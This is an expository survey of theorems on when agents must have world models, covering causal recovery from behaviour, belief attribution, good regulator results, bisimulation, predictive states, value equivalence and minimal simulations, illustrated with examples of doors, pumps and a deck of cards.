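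The condition is weaker for tasks with many steps, where the observer needs to know only what an action changes within the same time step. The procedure treats the previous action as another environment variable, so it can recover how that action affects the next state, even if the agent sees only part of the state. But the agent must also respond optimally to interventions on its own earlier action.

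Ceriscioli and Mohan also show that one robust agent can be enough to recover the causal model of an environment that several agents share, and that an observer can use this model to work out optimal policies for the others. These results require optimal agents. The workshop paper describes an extension to imperfect agents as work in progress, and the algorithm in the conference paper still relies on optimal policies. In the worst case, the number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

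### Agents that must notice the change themselves

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that get no description of their environment. Suppose a robot works in two houses whose doors look the same, but one opens with a push and the other with a pull. If the robot does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory when it reaches the door must usually differ between the houses.

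The paper measures this difference by total variation distance, which is 0 if the memory has the same distribution in both houses and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Suppose the robot always reaches the door, the right action is worth 1 more than the wrong one, later rewards are not discounted, and the robot's total shortfall in each house is at most 0.05. The distance must then be at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9, so someone who read the robot's memory could tell the houses apart at least 95% of the time.

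The robot is compared with one that already knows which house it is in, so the theorem applies only if something on the way to the door, such as the hallway, shows the robot where it is. The robot needs to know very little about causes, since a single bit meaning "push" or "pull" would be enough.

To recover transition probabilities from the memory, the paper also assumes that the memory is enough to predict the value of each action for a set of extra goals. These goals are chosen so that the values are averages over the possible next states. This nearly assumes the conclusion, since a memory that is enough to predict all those averages already contains the one-step predictions.

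### Why new environments can demand more than new goals

Richens and colleagues argue that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Their example has two variables, X and Y, that belong to the same time step. In the damp room, X can be the dampness and Y the sticking. Perhaps damp makes the door stick, or perhaps a sticking door makes the room damp, because people give up on airing it. With suitable probabilities, both explanations give the same four numbers:

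| Morning | Probability | If damp causes sticking | If sticking causes damp |
|---|---|---|---|
| damp, sticks | 0.35 | 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.4 × 0.875 |
| damp, free | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.25 |
| dry, sticks | 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.125 |
| dry, free | 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.75 |

In the simplest case, these probabilities are the same every morning, whatever happened the day before. The transition function then consists of the four numbers in the second column, which are all a planner needs to pursue any goal about dampness and sticking. A robot could therefore pursue all such goals perfectly without any information about which explanation is true.

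Now someone installs the humidifier. If damp causes sticking, the door will stick 70% of the time, and the robot should announce "sticks". If sticking causes damp, the door will stick 40% of the time, as before, and the robot should announce "free". A robot that assumes the wrong explanation loses, on average, 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

Training on more data from ordinary mornings will only make the four numbers more precise, so no learning method can find the right response from that data alone without further assumptions. Data from after the change can help. If the door sticks more often once the humidifier is running, dampness must affect the door.

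However, the line between a new goal and a new environment depends partly on how we describe the situation. If the robot could switch on the humidifier, the transition function would have a row for that action, showing whether the door sticks more often. The length of a time step matters too. If the robot checked the room every minute and the wood took an hour to swell, the dampness would come first, and the transition function would normally show that dampness affects the door later. The example therefore concerns changes that the agent can't make itself, to variables whose order in time it can't see.

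To show that new environments require *strictly* more than new goals do, one must also show that an agent prepared for every environment has what it needs for every goal. Richens and Everitt support this by pointing out that a causal network can be used to plan for other utilities, but their theorem recovers only the variables that influence the original utility. If sticking causes damp and the robot is scored only on sticking, it can be perfect in every environment while knowing nothing about dampness, and it would then be unprepared for the goal of keeping the room dry. The two theorems also apply to different settings, one to single decisions that leave the environment unchanged and the other to long sequences of actions that change it. The damp room shows that an agent can be competent at goals without being able to answer every causal question, but fully ranking the two abilities would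 require a proof in one common setting.

### How much of the ladder exists

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: what tends to occur together, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Richens and colleagues suggest an "agential version" of this hierarchy, in which different abilities provably require different degrees of causal knowledge. They leave developing it to future work, but theorems already exist for several of its levels.

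| Ability | What the agent's choices must encode | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| one-step goals in one environment | no individual transition probability | complete for optimal agents |
| long goals in one fully observed environment | the effects of the agent's own actions | covers imperfect agents |
| one goal under all local interventions, with decisions that leave the environment alone | the causal network upstream of the utility | covers agents with low regret |
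| the same, with decisions that change the environment | the same network, given the decision's immediate effects | optimal agents only |

The second rung already involves some causal knowledge. Nayebi points out that if choosing an action amounts to intervening, the recovered transition function belongs to Pearl's second level, because it gives the results of actions, not just what tends to follow them. But the function doesn't determine how variables within one time step affect each other.

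The only result for the third level is negative. Suppose two doors each have a hidden catch that moves at random before every attempt, so that pushing works half the time and so does pulling. On the first door, the catch always blocks both actions or neither. On the second, it always blocks exactly one, so pulling would have worked whenever a push failed. The two doors have the same transition function, and a robot can't push and pull at the same moment, so even perfect performance on goals about future events can't show which door it has. Nayebi proves that, in general, the transition function doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The exception is an environment without randomness, where the transition function gives the one result that each action would have had. None of these theorems identifies an ability that would require knowing what a different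 action would have done.

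## Attributing beliefs to an agent from outside

The theorems about goals and changed environments show that if an agent does well enough, the model an observer recovers from its choices must roughly match its true environment. In another group of results, an agent has a model if an observer can explain what it does by assigning it consistent beliefs and goals, even if those beliefs are false.

### Preferences that fit a probability

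The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known result of this kind in 1954. It concerns acts, which assign a consequence to every possible state of the world. Suppose one act gives a robot a fresh battery if the door sticks tomorrow, and another gives it the same battery if the room is damp. Because the prize is the same, a robot that prefers the first act seems to consider the door sticking more likely than the room being damp.

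Savage proposed seven postulates about how an agent ranks acts. *On rereading Savage* (2021) gives the full theorem: the ranking satisfies the postulates if and only if there are a unique probability P and a bounded utility U such that the agent ranks every act f by its expected utility, Σ P(s) U(f(s)). The agent behaves as if it had P and U, but it need not be aware of either.

The exact numbers depend on the sixth postulate, because the first five don't guarantee a unique probability (*Great Expectations. Part I*). The sixth requires that an observer can divide the possible states into parts so small that changing the consequence in any one of them won't reverse a preference. For example, the states might include the results of a long series of coin tosses. The observer can then offer the robot a choice between a battery if the door sticks and a battery if the tosses give one of a chosen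 set of results, and enlarge that set until the robot's preference flips. The set is an adjustable threshold, much like the number k in the 2025 theorem. *Subjective Causality* (2024) extends the approach to acts that intervene on variables, and represents the agent's preferences with a set of causal equations as well as a probability and a utility.

Richens and colleagues object that such a fit gives no information about what the agent has learned. Their example is a purely random policy. If a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to push or wait, and doesn't care whether the door opens, an observer can say it believes the door opens 30% of the time, or 90%.

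This robot falls outside Savage's theorem because the postulates exclude an agent that is indifferent to everything. But the same point holds for an agent that meets all seven. A robot could rank every bet as if the swollen door opened 90% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. Savage's theorem would then give a unique probability of 0.9 that the door opens. The postulates test whether an agent's preferences are consistent with one another, which they can be even when the probability they imply is wrong.

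The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that treating something as a rational agent, with beliefs and desires, is a stance an observer can choose to take. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes an observer who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs and looks for an imagined environment and a goal for which those responses are optimal. The paper proves that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. Only deterministic systems can be the unique best solution for some environment and goal. For example, if tossing a coin to decide whether to push is optimal, always pushing is optimal too.

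The beliefs in these interpretations can change even when the agent has sensed nothing new. Suppose a robot has to press the correct one of two buttons at least once, gets no sign of whether it has succeeded, and starts with a 60% belief in the left button. Its best plan is to press left and then right. The second press makes sense if the observer now attributes to it certainty that the right button is correct. If the left button was correct, the robot has already succeeded and its next action doesn't matter, so it should plan for the case where it hasn't yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. The attributed beliefs take account of what the robot has sensed and also assume that it has not yet succeeded.

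### A recovered model that may be false

Richens and colleagues describe a variant of their own theorem that works like a representation theorem. They replace the assumption that the agent does well in the real environment with the assumption that it does well according to its own model M:

P_M(agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible P_M

Here P_M is a probability calculated from M. The proof and procedure stay the same, but the procedure now returns M, with the same error bound.

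Suppose a robot believes that the swollen door opens on 60% of pushes. For each k, an observer asks it to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" successes in 10 trials. Under the robot's model, the chance of more than 5 successes is 0.63 and the chance of at most 6 is 0.62. So the robot switches to "at most k" at k = 6, and the observer's estimate is 0.6.

The robot performs badly in the real environment. At k = 5 it aims for more than 5 successes, which has a true chance of 0.05, when the alternative has a chance of 0.95. Its failure rate is about 0.95, so the original theorem guarantees almost nothing about the door. But the estimate of 0.6 is still a good measurement of what the robot believes. The same answers can therefore support a conclusion about the environment or about the agent, depending on which of the two assumptions is true.

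The variant assumes that an agent has a model, so it can't establish that one exists. It could still help someone find an agent's mistakes. It also requires less than Savage's theorem does. The observer needs only the agent's preferred actions rather than a ranking of every act, and the agent may be somewhat inconsistent with its own model, as a poor planner would be.

### Reading internal states as beliefs

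Everything so far uses only what the agent does. A related approach, noted in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), assigns beliefs to the system's internal states. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) calls such an assignment an interpretation map.

One of their examples is a counter, which can also be applied to the door. The count starts at zero, rises by one when a push opens the door and falls by one when a push fails. An observer chooses to interpret the count as a belief about whether the door is loose (75% of pushes work) or stiff (only 25% work). The second column of the table gives the belief for each count. The third gives the belief under a different interpretation, in which the success rates of the loose and stiff doors are further apart.

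| Count | Belief that the door is loose, if the rates are 75% and 25% | Belief that it is loose, if the rates are 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

When the observer fills in these columns, if an input takes the machine from one state to another, the belief assigned to the second state must be the result of updating the belief assigned to the first. In the first reading, for example, the belief at a count of 1 is 0.75. If the next push works, Bayes' rule gives 0.75 × 0.75 / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9, so the observer must assign 0.9 to a count of 2. The observer also supplies the model used for this updating, which describes how the hidden state changes and produces inputs.

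Both readings pass the test at every count, so inspecting the counter could not show which is right. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor allow that something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention, might settle this. The test also does not depend on the real environment. If the door actually opens half the time, or someone has wired the counter to a rain gauge, the reading is wrong but still consistent.

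The test does exclude some machines. If an input that the model allows can take a machine from one state to either of two others, both of those states must be assigned the same belief, because Bayes' rule gives only one updated belief. In a finite machine where any input could lead from any state to any other, every state must therefore have the same belief. This makes exact consistency fragile. If an electrical fault could change a robot's memory from any state to any other, whatever the input, the memory could be assigned only one unchanging belief, however rare the fault.

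The test also sets no limits on which state the machine enters after an input that is impossible under the model. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor describe a machine with three states: unsure, certain of 1 and certain of 2. Its input directly reveals a hidden number that never changes. If the machine is certain of 1 and then receives a 2, it can jump to another state at random without making the interpretation inconsistent. They compare this to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction.

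Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals and actions. The observer chooses a POMDP with a reward. The system must update correctly and also take the best action for whatever belief the observer assigns to its present state. In one example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability of one of two hidden states. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above, which is the optimal policy for a textbook problem. The machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

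Dennett recommended treating something as an agent when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Biehl and Virgo check only that the interpretation of a system as an agent is consistent with how the system works inside, so an interpretation can pass their test without being useful.

### Regulation and belief as two descriptions of one set

Virgo and colleagues use interpretation maps to prove a good regulator theorem for embodied agents. Conant and Ashby defined a model as a mapping from the system to the regulator's responses, but in this theorem a model is a set of beliefs that an observer can attribute to the regulator. The theorem covers every good regulator, including one that senses only part of its environment.

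The agent and its environment are two deterministic machines joined in a loop. The agent is a Moore machine with states X, a readout function r that gives its action in each state, and an update function u that gives its next state after a sensor reading. The environment is a Mealy machine with states Y and a single function e, which takes the current state and the agent's action and returns the next state and a sensor reading. In each step, the agent acts, the environment changes and produces a reading, and the agent updates its state.

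For example, suppose the water level in a cellar tank can be low, middle or high. The water rises one level per step when the pump is off and falls one level per step when it is on. A sensor reads "wet" if the new level is middle or high and "dry" if it is low. The controller has two states, on and off. It switches the pump on after a wet reading and off after a dry one.

| Now | What happens | Next |
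|---|---|---|
| off, low | rises to middle, reads wet | on, middle |
| off, middle | rises to high, reads wet | on, high |
| off, high | overflows and stays high, reads wet | on, high |
| on, low | stays low, reads dry | off, low |
| on, middle | falls to low, reads dry | off, low |
| on, high | falls to middle, reads wet | on, middle |

The observer first chooses a good set G, which contains the acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. If the goal is to avoid an overflow, G can contain every combination except "off, high". In other cases G might restrict only the environment's state, as with a thermostat, or only the agent's, as with an animal's body temperature.

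The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R, called a regulating set, that is forward-closed, meaning that whenever the current combination is in R, the next one is too. If the system starts in R, it therefore stays in G forever. One regulating set for the pump contains "off, low", "on, middle" and "on, high".

The observer can now read beliefs from R. The agent's belief in state x, written ψ(x), is the set of environment states that R pairs with x. When the controller is off, it believes that the tank is low. When it is on, it believes that the tank is middle or high. These beliefs only separate possible environment states from impossible ones, without assigning probabilities.

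To see how such a belief should change, imagine a person who knows that the environment's state is somewhere in a set B, takes action a and receives reading s. The person can work out where each state in B would lead and keep only the results that fit the reading. Virgo and colleagues call the resulting set update(B, a, s). They also let the person forget, by adopting any larger set that contains this one. A belief map is consistent if, for every state x and reading s,

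update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

The pump controller meets this condition:

| Controller's state and belief | Reading | Levels that fit | Next state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| off: low | wet | middle | on: middle or high |
| off: low | dry | none | off: low |
| on: middle or high | wet | middle | on: middle or high |
| on: middle or high | dry | low | off: low |

The first and third rows involve forgetting. The reading shows that the tank is at the middle level, but the next belief also allows it to be high. If forgetting were not allowed, this interpretation would fail, because the controller has no third state in which to store the more precise belief. In the second row, the reading can't occur if the belief is true, so the condition holds automatically. If the observer instead decided that "on" meant "the tank is high", the interpretation would be inconsistent. After the controller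 switched on with the tank low, the level would be middle, but the belief would allow only high.

The proof that regulating and having such beliefs are equivalent is short. Suppose R is forward-closed, and take any environment state y in ψ(x), so that (x, y) is in R. The agent takes action r(x), the environment moves to y′ and produces the reading s, and the agent moves to u(x, s). Since R is forward-closed, the new combination (u(x, s), y′) is also in R, so y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). This holds for every y in ψ(x), so the agent's next belief contains every environment state that fits the reading, as the consistency condition requires. Each step also works in reverse, so a consistent belief map gives a forward-closed set.

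The other two properties also translate into conditions on beliefs. R is non-empty exactly when the agent's belief is non-empty in at least one of its states. Let φ(x) be the set of environment states that G pairs with x, which is what the agent "wants" in state x. Then R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) is contained in φ(x) for every x, meaning that the agent always believes its goal is met. An agent is therefore a good regulator if and only if an observer, using the true environment as the model, can attribute consistent beliefs to it under which it always expects to succeed.

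### What the equivalence costs

This result holds in both directions, as a characterization of agents with models should. But it does so by making "has a model of this environment" mean almost the same as "can regulate this environment". The same pump controller would prevent an overflow in a tank with fifty levels and a sensor halfway up, so by the theorem it can be interpreted as having a model of that tank too, even though the controller has only two states. The detail about the fifty levels comes from the observer's description of the tank.

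Unlike in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the observer here must know the environment's rule e from the start to check that R is forward-closed. The present theorem therefore can't be used to learn about an unfamiliar environment by studying an agent that copes with it.

The pump's beliefs are nonetheless richer than those in the internal model principle. Baltieri and colleagues had already proved that a controller that models a system in the sense of that principle can be interpreted as having set-valued beliefs about it. Those beliefs never depend on the readings, and no two of them overlap. The pump's beliefs depend on the reading. When the pump is on, "wet" and "dry" lead to different conclusions about the level.

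The lack of probabilities is a more serious limitation. Virgo and colleagues expect the theorem to extend easily to environments where several outcomes are possible, but not to ones where the outcomes have probabilities. A description that only lists possible outcomes can't distinguish a door that opens on 30% of pushes from one that opens on 90%. *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation* (Baltieri and Virgo, 2026) shows that Bayesian updating comes from the same general construction that computer scientists use to turn a machine with several possible next states into one that tracks sets of states. This connects beliefs about what is possible to beliefs about what is probable, but it doesn't supply a probabilistic version of the regulator theorem.

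### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues test their theorem on a doorstop, whose job is to hold a door open. It has one state, one action and one possible reading. It is a good regulator because there is a set of situations in which the door is open and stays open. The theorem therefore lets us attribute to it the belief that the world is in one of those situations. The attributed belief is the same at the next step, which is consistent because the set is forward-closed.

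The environment in this model can be arbitrarily complicated, with people, furniture and gusts of wind. Virgo and colleagues still call the interpretation trivial, because the belief doesn't depend on the doorstop's state, and they don't recommend taking it seriously. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers of regulators should always begin by building a model, since a person can make a doorstop without modeling the wind.

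Their opposite example is a detective, who questions witnesses and rules out suspects until only the culprit is left. The detective's internal state after each interview depends on what the witness said, and the belief that the observer assigns to that state narrows as the detective rules out suspects. The detective succeeds only by responding to information, so we expect the attributed model to reflect what the detective knows.

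Many systems lie between the doorstop and the detective, including simple robots that rely partly on their bodies and surroundings to carry out their tasks. Virgo and colleagues don't offer a measure of where a system falls on this scale. They argue that any theorem stating that every good regulator has a model must cover doorstops, and that theirs does so explicitly by allowing trivial models. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but it means their definition of a model doesn't capture the distinction most people care about, between the doorstop and the detective.

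### How much the observer supplies

According to Virgo and colleagues, an observer has to choose where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. The last choice is the choice of R. They conclude that a model is partly imposed by the observer, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

Observers can attribute different goals and beliefs to the same pump controller. One could say its goal is to prevent an overflow, and another that its goal is never to run the pump when the tank is low, which might damage the pump. If the system starts at "off, low", the controller meets both goals. The first goal alone has six possible regulating sets. An observer who picks the smallest would say the controller is always certain of the level, while one who picks the largest would say it knows nothing about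 the level when the pump is on.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues, including Richens, reach a similar conclusion about agency itself. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on a choice of reference frame, which determines its boundary and what counts as the source of its actions, as a meaningful goal and as adapting. For example, the boundary of an agent controlled by a neural network could include the whole network or only its last few layers. This matters for world models too, because the narrower boundary might leave the part that keeps track of the door outside the agent. Goals are also hard to pin down, because a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour.

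*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The objection is too strong. A car's speed also depends on a reference frame, yet everyone who uses the same frame gets the same speed. Once two observers agree on a boundary, a goal and a regulating set, they can likewise check whether the beliefs are consistent and get the same answer. But nobody has a rule for converting beliefs from one frame to another, as physicists do for speeds, so two observers who choose different frames for the pump are left with two different models of it.

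Virgo and colleagues suggest two ways to remove the observer. One is to study every possible boundary, goal and regulating set together. This partly works for the pump. Under all six regulating sets for preventing an overflow, the controller has different beliefs when it is on and when it is off, and when off it never believes that the tank might be high. But these facts depend on the goal. Under the goal "anything is acceptable", R can contain every combination, and the controller's belief is then the same in both states. A full study would therefore have to describe how the beliefs vary with the goal, because very little would be true under every goal.

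The other way is to score the choices numerically and keep the best. For the pump, a score that rewarded definite beliefs would select the smallest regulating set, while one that rewarded success from many starting points would select the largest. The observer still has to choose which score to use.

Virgo and colleagues also mention a biological alternative, in which the good set is the set of states where the system still exists. This makes the goal less arbitrary for an animal, which dies if its body temperature strays too far. It is less helpful for a machine like the pump controller, which can fail at its job and let the cellar flood but still exist afterward.

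An observer has less to decide when an agent is goal-conditioned, meaning that it takes goals as input. The observer can change the goal and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to suit it, so an experiment can contradict the attribution of a goal. The pump controller has no such input, so its behaviour can't show whether it is there to protect the cellar or the pump. Even with a goal-conditioned agent, the observer still has to decide where the agent's boundary lies.

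## How much detail a world model may leave out

The pump controller has only two states but can keep a tank with fifty levels from overflowing. Two states may be too few to count as a model of the tank, or they may be all the job requires. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a model as an estimate of the full transition function, but few tasks need a probability for every state, action and next state. A general definition must specify which differences a model may ignore, and the main proposals give different results even for a very simple environment.

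Suppose a robot can push a door or leave it alone once a day, and a spring closes the door overnight. A push always opens the door when the room is dry, but when the room is damp, it works only if a catch is free. The catch has a 30% chance of being free each day, regardless of what happened before. The room has a 90% chance of staying in the same condition from one day to the next. A dial shows the robot whether the room is damp, but the robot can't see the catch.

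| State | Result of a push | Chance of a dry room tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| dry, catch free | opens | 0.9 |
| dry, catch stuck | opens | 0.9 |
| damp, catch free | opens | 0.1 |
| damp, catch stuck | stays shut | 0.1 |

### Merging states that behave alike

Bisimulation merges states that behave in the same way whatever the agent does. A grouping of the states is a bisimulation if any two states s and s′ in the same group satisfy

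P(y, C | s, a) = P(y, C | s′, a)

for every action a, output y and group C. The output is whatever the agent receives, such as an observation or a reward. The two states must give the same outputs with the same probabilities and lead to the same groups, though not necessarily to the same states.

Bisimulation gives a model with three states. It groups the two dry states together because the catch makes no difference in a dry room. It separates the two damp states because a push opens the door only if the catch is free. The damp state with a free catch also stays separate from the dry states, because a push opens the door in all of them but they lead to different weather tomorrow.

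This condition is very strict. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that any difference in reward, however small, keeps two states apart even if they match in every other way. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) likewise finds bisimulation too stringent and replaces the yes-or-no condition with a distance:

d(x, y) = the maximum over actions a of |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γ W(x, y, a)

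Here r is the expected reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. W is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn the distribution over x's next states into the distribution over y's. Since W is measured using d, d appears on both sides of the equation, but only one d solves it.

For example, suppose a robot earns a point whenever it opens a door. One door opens on 30% of pushes and another on 31%, and the robot always stays at the same door. The expected rewards differ by 0.01 per push, and the distance d between the two situations stays the same after each push. With γ = 0.9, this gives d = 0.01 + 0.9d, so d = 0.1. The best achievable values of two states cannot differ by more than d. Here they are 3.0 and 3.1, so they differ by exactly d. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup,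 2012) extends such distances to continuous environments.

Someone still has to decide which states to merge, because a chain of small distances can connect very different states. A door that opens 30% of the time is close to one that opens 31% of the time, which is close to one that opens 32% of the time, and so on up to a door that always opens. The distance also depends on the action that separates two states most, so two doors can count as far apart because they would respond differently if the robot rammed them, even if ramming a door is never a good choice.

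### Grouping histories by what they predict

Bisimulation starts from a list of states that an engineer has written down. Computational mechanics, a field that studies how much memory it takes to predict a process, starts from what an observer can see. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, put two histories h and h′ in the same group if

P(future observations | h, future actions) = P(future observations | h′, future actions)

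for every possible sequence of future actions. They call each group a causal state, although it need not say anything about causes in the sense of a causal graph. The causal states and the transitions between them form a model called the ε-transducer.

The damp door has two causal states, one for histories that end with the dial on "dry" and one for histories that end with it on "damp". Nothing in the history reveals the position of the catch, so the model only needs to record that pushes in a damp room work 30% of the time. If someone cut a window in the door so that the robot could see the catch, the robot could tell the two damp states apart, and the model would need three states again. The size of the smallest predictive model therefore depends on the agent's sensors as well as on the environment.

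Causal states can also outnumber the hidden states. For the door that is either loose (75% of pushes work) or stiff (25%), the chance that the next push works starts at 0.5. It rises to 0.625 after one success and to 0.7 after two. Each further success raises it again, but it never reaches 0.75, so the door has infinitely many causal states even though it has only two hidden states.

Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, get a smaller count by describing a system's state by the probabilities of a few tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as pushing the door and seeing it open. The probabilities for all possible tests form an infinite table with a row for each history and a column for each test, where each cell gives the test's chance of success after that history. The system's linear dimension is the rank of this table, which is the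 smallest number of columns whose weighted sums give all the others.

The table for the loose-or-stiff door has infinitely many different rows, but its linear dimension is two. An observer who knows the chance that the next push works and the chance that it fails can calculate everything else. For instance, the chance that the next two pushes both work is always 0.8125 times the first number minus 0.1875 times the second. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014) measures a system's complexity by its linear dimension. A POMDP needs at least as many hidden states as the linear dimension, and Singh and colleagues cite a system of dimension three that no finite POMDP can describe.

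How much of its history an agent must keep also depends on how it acts. Barnett and Crutchfield measure this by the entropy of the causal states that the agent's actions bring about. At the original sticking door, a robot that always waits always finds the door closed, so it needs 0 bits. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between pushing and waiting finds the door open about 41% of the time and needs 0.98 bits. Barnett and Crutchfield also take the maximum over all ways of acting, which gives one number for the environment itself.

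### Keeping only what affects value

Letcher and colleagues treated value equivalence as an obstacle, because many environments can fit the same Q-value. The same property helps someone who wants to build a simple model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that a model with limited capacity should cover only what planning will use.

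Many planning methods find the value of a policy π by repeating an update. The update takes any function v that gives each state a number and returns a new one:

T_π v(s) = expected reward now + γ × expected v of the next state

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if the update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

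Suppose each push at the damp door uses one unit of battery, and an engineer wants to compare "always push" with "always wait". With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always pushing uses a discounted total of 10 units and always waiting uses none, whatever the state of the door. Any transition function therefore gives the correct values for these two policies, even one in which the room stays damp forever, so the simplest adequate model has a single state.

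If the robot instead earns a point for each opening, the value of "always push" depends on the state. It is 7.75 in a dry room, 5.95 in a damp room with the catch free, and 4.95 in a damp room with the catch stuck. A model with access to the full state then needs the same three groups as bisimulation.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it. The transition function of the damp door has 24 independent probabilities, three for each of the eight combinations of state and action. With both policies in the set, requiring the update to be right for a constant function, as in the battery example, fixes none of them. Each further function fixes eight more numbers, provided it isn't a combination of earlier ones. After three such functions, only the true transition function remains. The theorem of Richens and colleagues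 may be able to recover so much because its goals are varied enough to leave none of the probabilities undetermined.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model give each policy in a chosen set its correct value, not that it get every update right for arbitrary functions. Even when the set includes all policies, many models can meet this requirement, and any policy that is optimal in one of them is also optimal in the real environment. A model can also be wrong about a feature, such as the colour of the door, if no policy in the set has a value that depends on it. The value of a policy that pushes only when the door is blue does depend on colour, so someone must exclude such policies before the model can leave colour out. But if the set also leaves out the only optimal policy, the model may undervalue that policy, and an agent that plans with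 the model may choose a worse one.

The least detailed kind of model groups states only by their best action. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of groupings that runs from bisimulation to this one. A robot that gets points when the door opens and loses none for pushing should push every day, so all four states of the damp door fall into one group. The grouping preserves the best policy but discards the 30%. It's closer to a list of instructions than to a model, much like the mapping that Conant and Ashby accepted. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that no single grouping is likely to be best in general, because the choice depends largely on the agent's objectives.

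### The smallest world that an agent can't tell from the real one

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) consider how to test AI agents in a simulated world before releasing them. Detailed simulations take a lot of computation, so they ask how small a simulation can be if no agent, however clever, could tell it from the detailed one. Like the philosophers' brain in a vat, the agent has access only to its interface, so the smaller simulation only has to preserve the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. The tester builds this model, but the results also limit what the agent could learn.

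Every interface has at least one faithful model, which stores the entire history. Rosas and colleagues compare it to Funes, a Borges character who can't forget anything. Bisimulation can compress a model without changing the interface, but it may not produce the smallest possible model, because it can merge only states that behave identically.

Suppose a door can open by a push or a pull, and a dial shows which would work today: both, only pushing, only pulling or neither. The dial moves to a random position after each attempt. Bisimulation can't merge any of the four states. But since the robot can try only one action a day, the chance of any future sequence of events follows a simple rule:

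both = only pushing + only pulling − neither

Three states are therefore enough if the model may describe "both" as a mixture with weights 1, 1 and −1. No model with three ordinary states can do this, because its mixtures would have to include all four combinations of certain success and certain failure. Rosas and colleagues show that models with such negative "probabilities" can always reach the minimum size. However, nobody can simulate their hidden states one by one, since a state can't occur with probability −1. The states also no longer describe anything a person could recognise.

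A tester may instead want to know what an agent could work out for itself. For this, Rosas and colleagues consider predictive models, whose states contain no information about the future beyond what the history provides. They prove that bisimulation turns every predictive model of an interface into the same one, the ε-transducer. The ε-transducer is therefore the smallest model an agent could keep up to date from its own experience without losing predictive information. But it can have infinitely many states, as it does for the loose-or-stiff door, even though a tester could simulate that door with two hidden states.

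In one example from Rosas and colleagues, a robot sees only the colour of the top card in a deck of 13 and can either move that card to the bottom or shuffle. The deck has 13!, or about six billion, possible orders. They suggest that the robot need only count the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states. That is too few, because cards moved to the bottom eventually return to the top, so their order matters. Tracking the sequence of colours still takes only a few thousand states, so the example shows how much a faithful model can leave out.

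Some testers also want to run a model backwards to find out what led to a bad outcome. This works step by step only if the probabilities of the previous state depend only on the present state and the last action. Shuffling the deck breaks this condition, but moving a card from top to bottom or back again doesn't. Even when a model can't run backwards, a tester can calculate which starting states were likely, given everything that happened afterwards. Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single model can be best in every respect. They cover only perfect copies of an interface and leave approximate ones to future work.

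### Two wrong models of one door

If a model is allowed to be slightly wrong, its quality depends on how one measures the error. Suppose 30% of pushes open a door, 1% jam it and 69% do nothing. Model A gives the right chance of opening but no chance of jamming. Model B gives the right chance of jamming but a 33% chance of opening.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| largest error | 0.01 | 0.03 |
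| average error over the three outcomes | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| largest error relative to the true probability | 100% | 10% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | infinite | 0.002 |

A is better by the first two measures, and B is better by the others. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a model predicts data from the real environment, and it is infinite for A because A assigns zero probability to something that happens. The ε of Richens and colleagues limits only the largest error, so A is better by that measure.

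Weighting errors by a task doesn't make one model better overall either, because which model is better depends on the task. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for an opening, loses nothing for a jam and earns 0.31 for waiting. It should wait, because pushing earns only 0.30 on average. A robot with model A waits, but one with model B expects 0.33 from pushing and pushes. Now suppose the robot loses 50 points for a jam and earns nothing for waiting. It should still wait, because pushing loses 0.2 points on average, but this time the robot with model A pushes and the one with model B waits.

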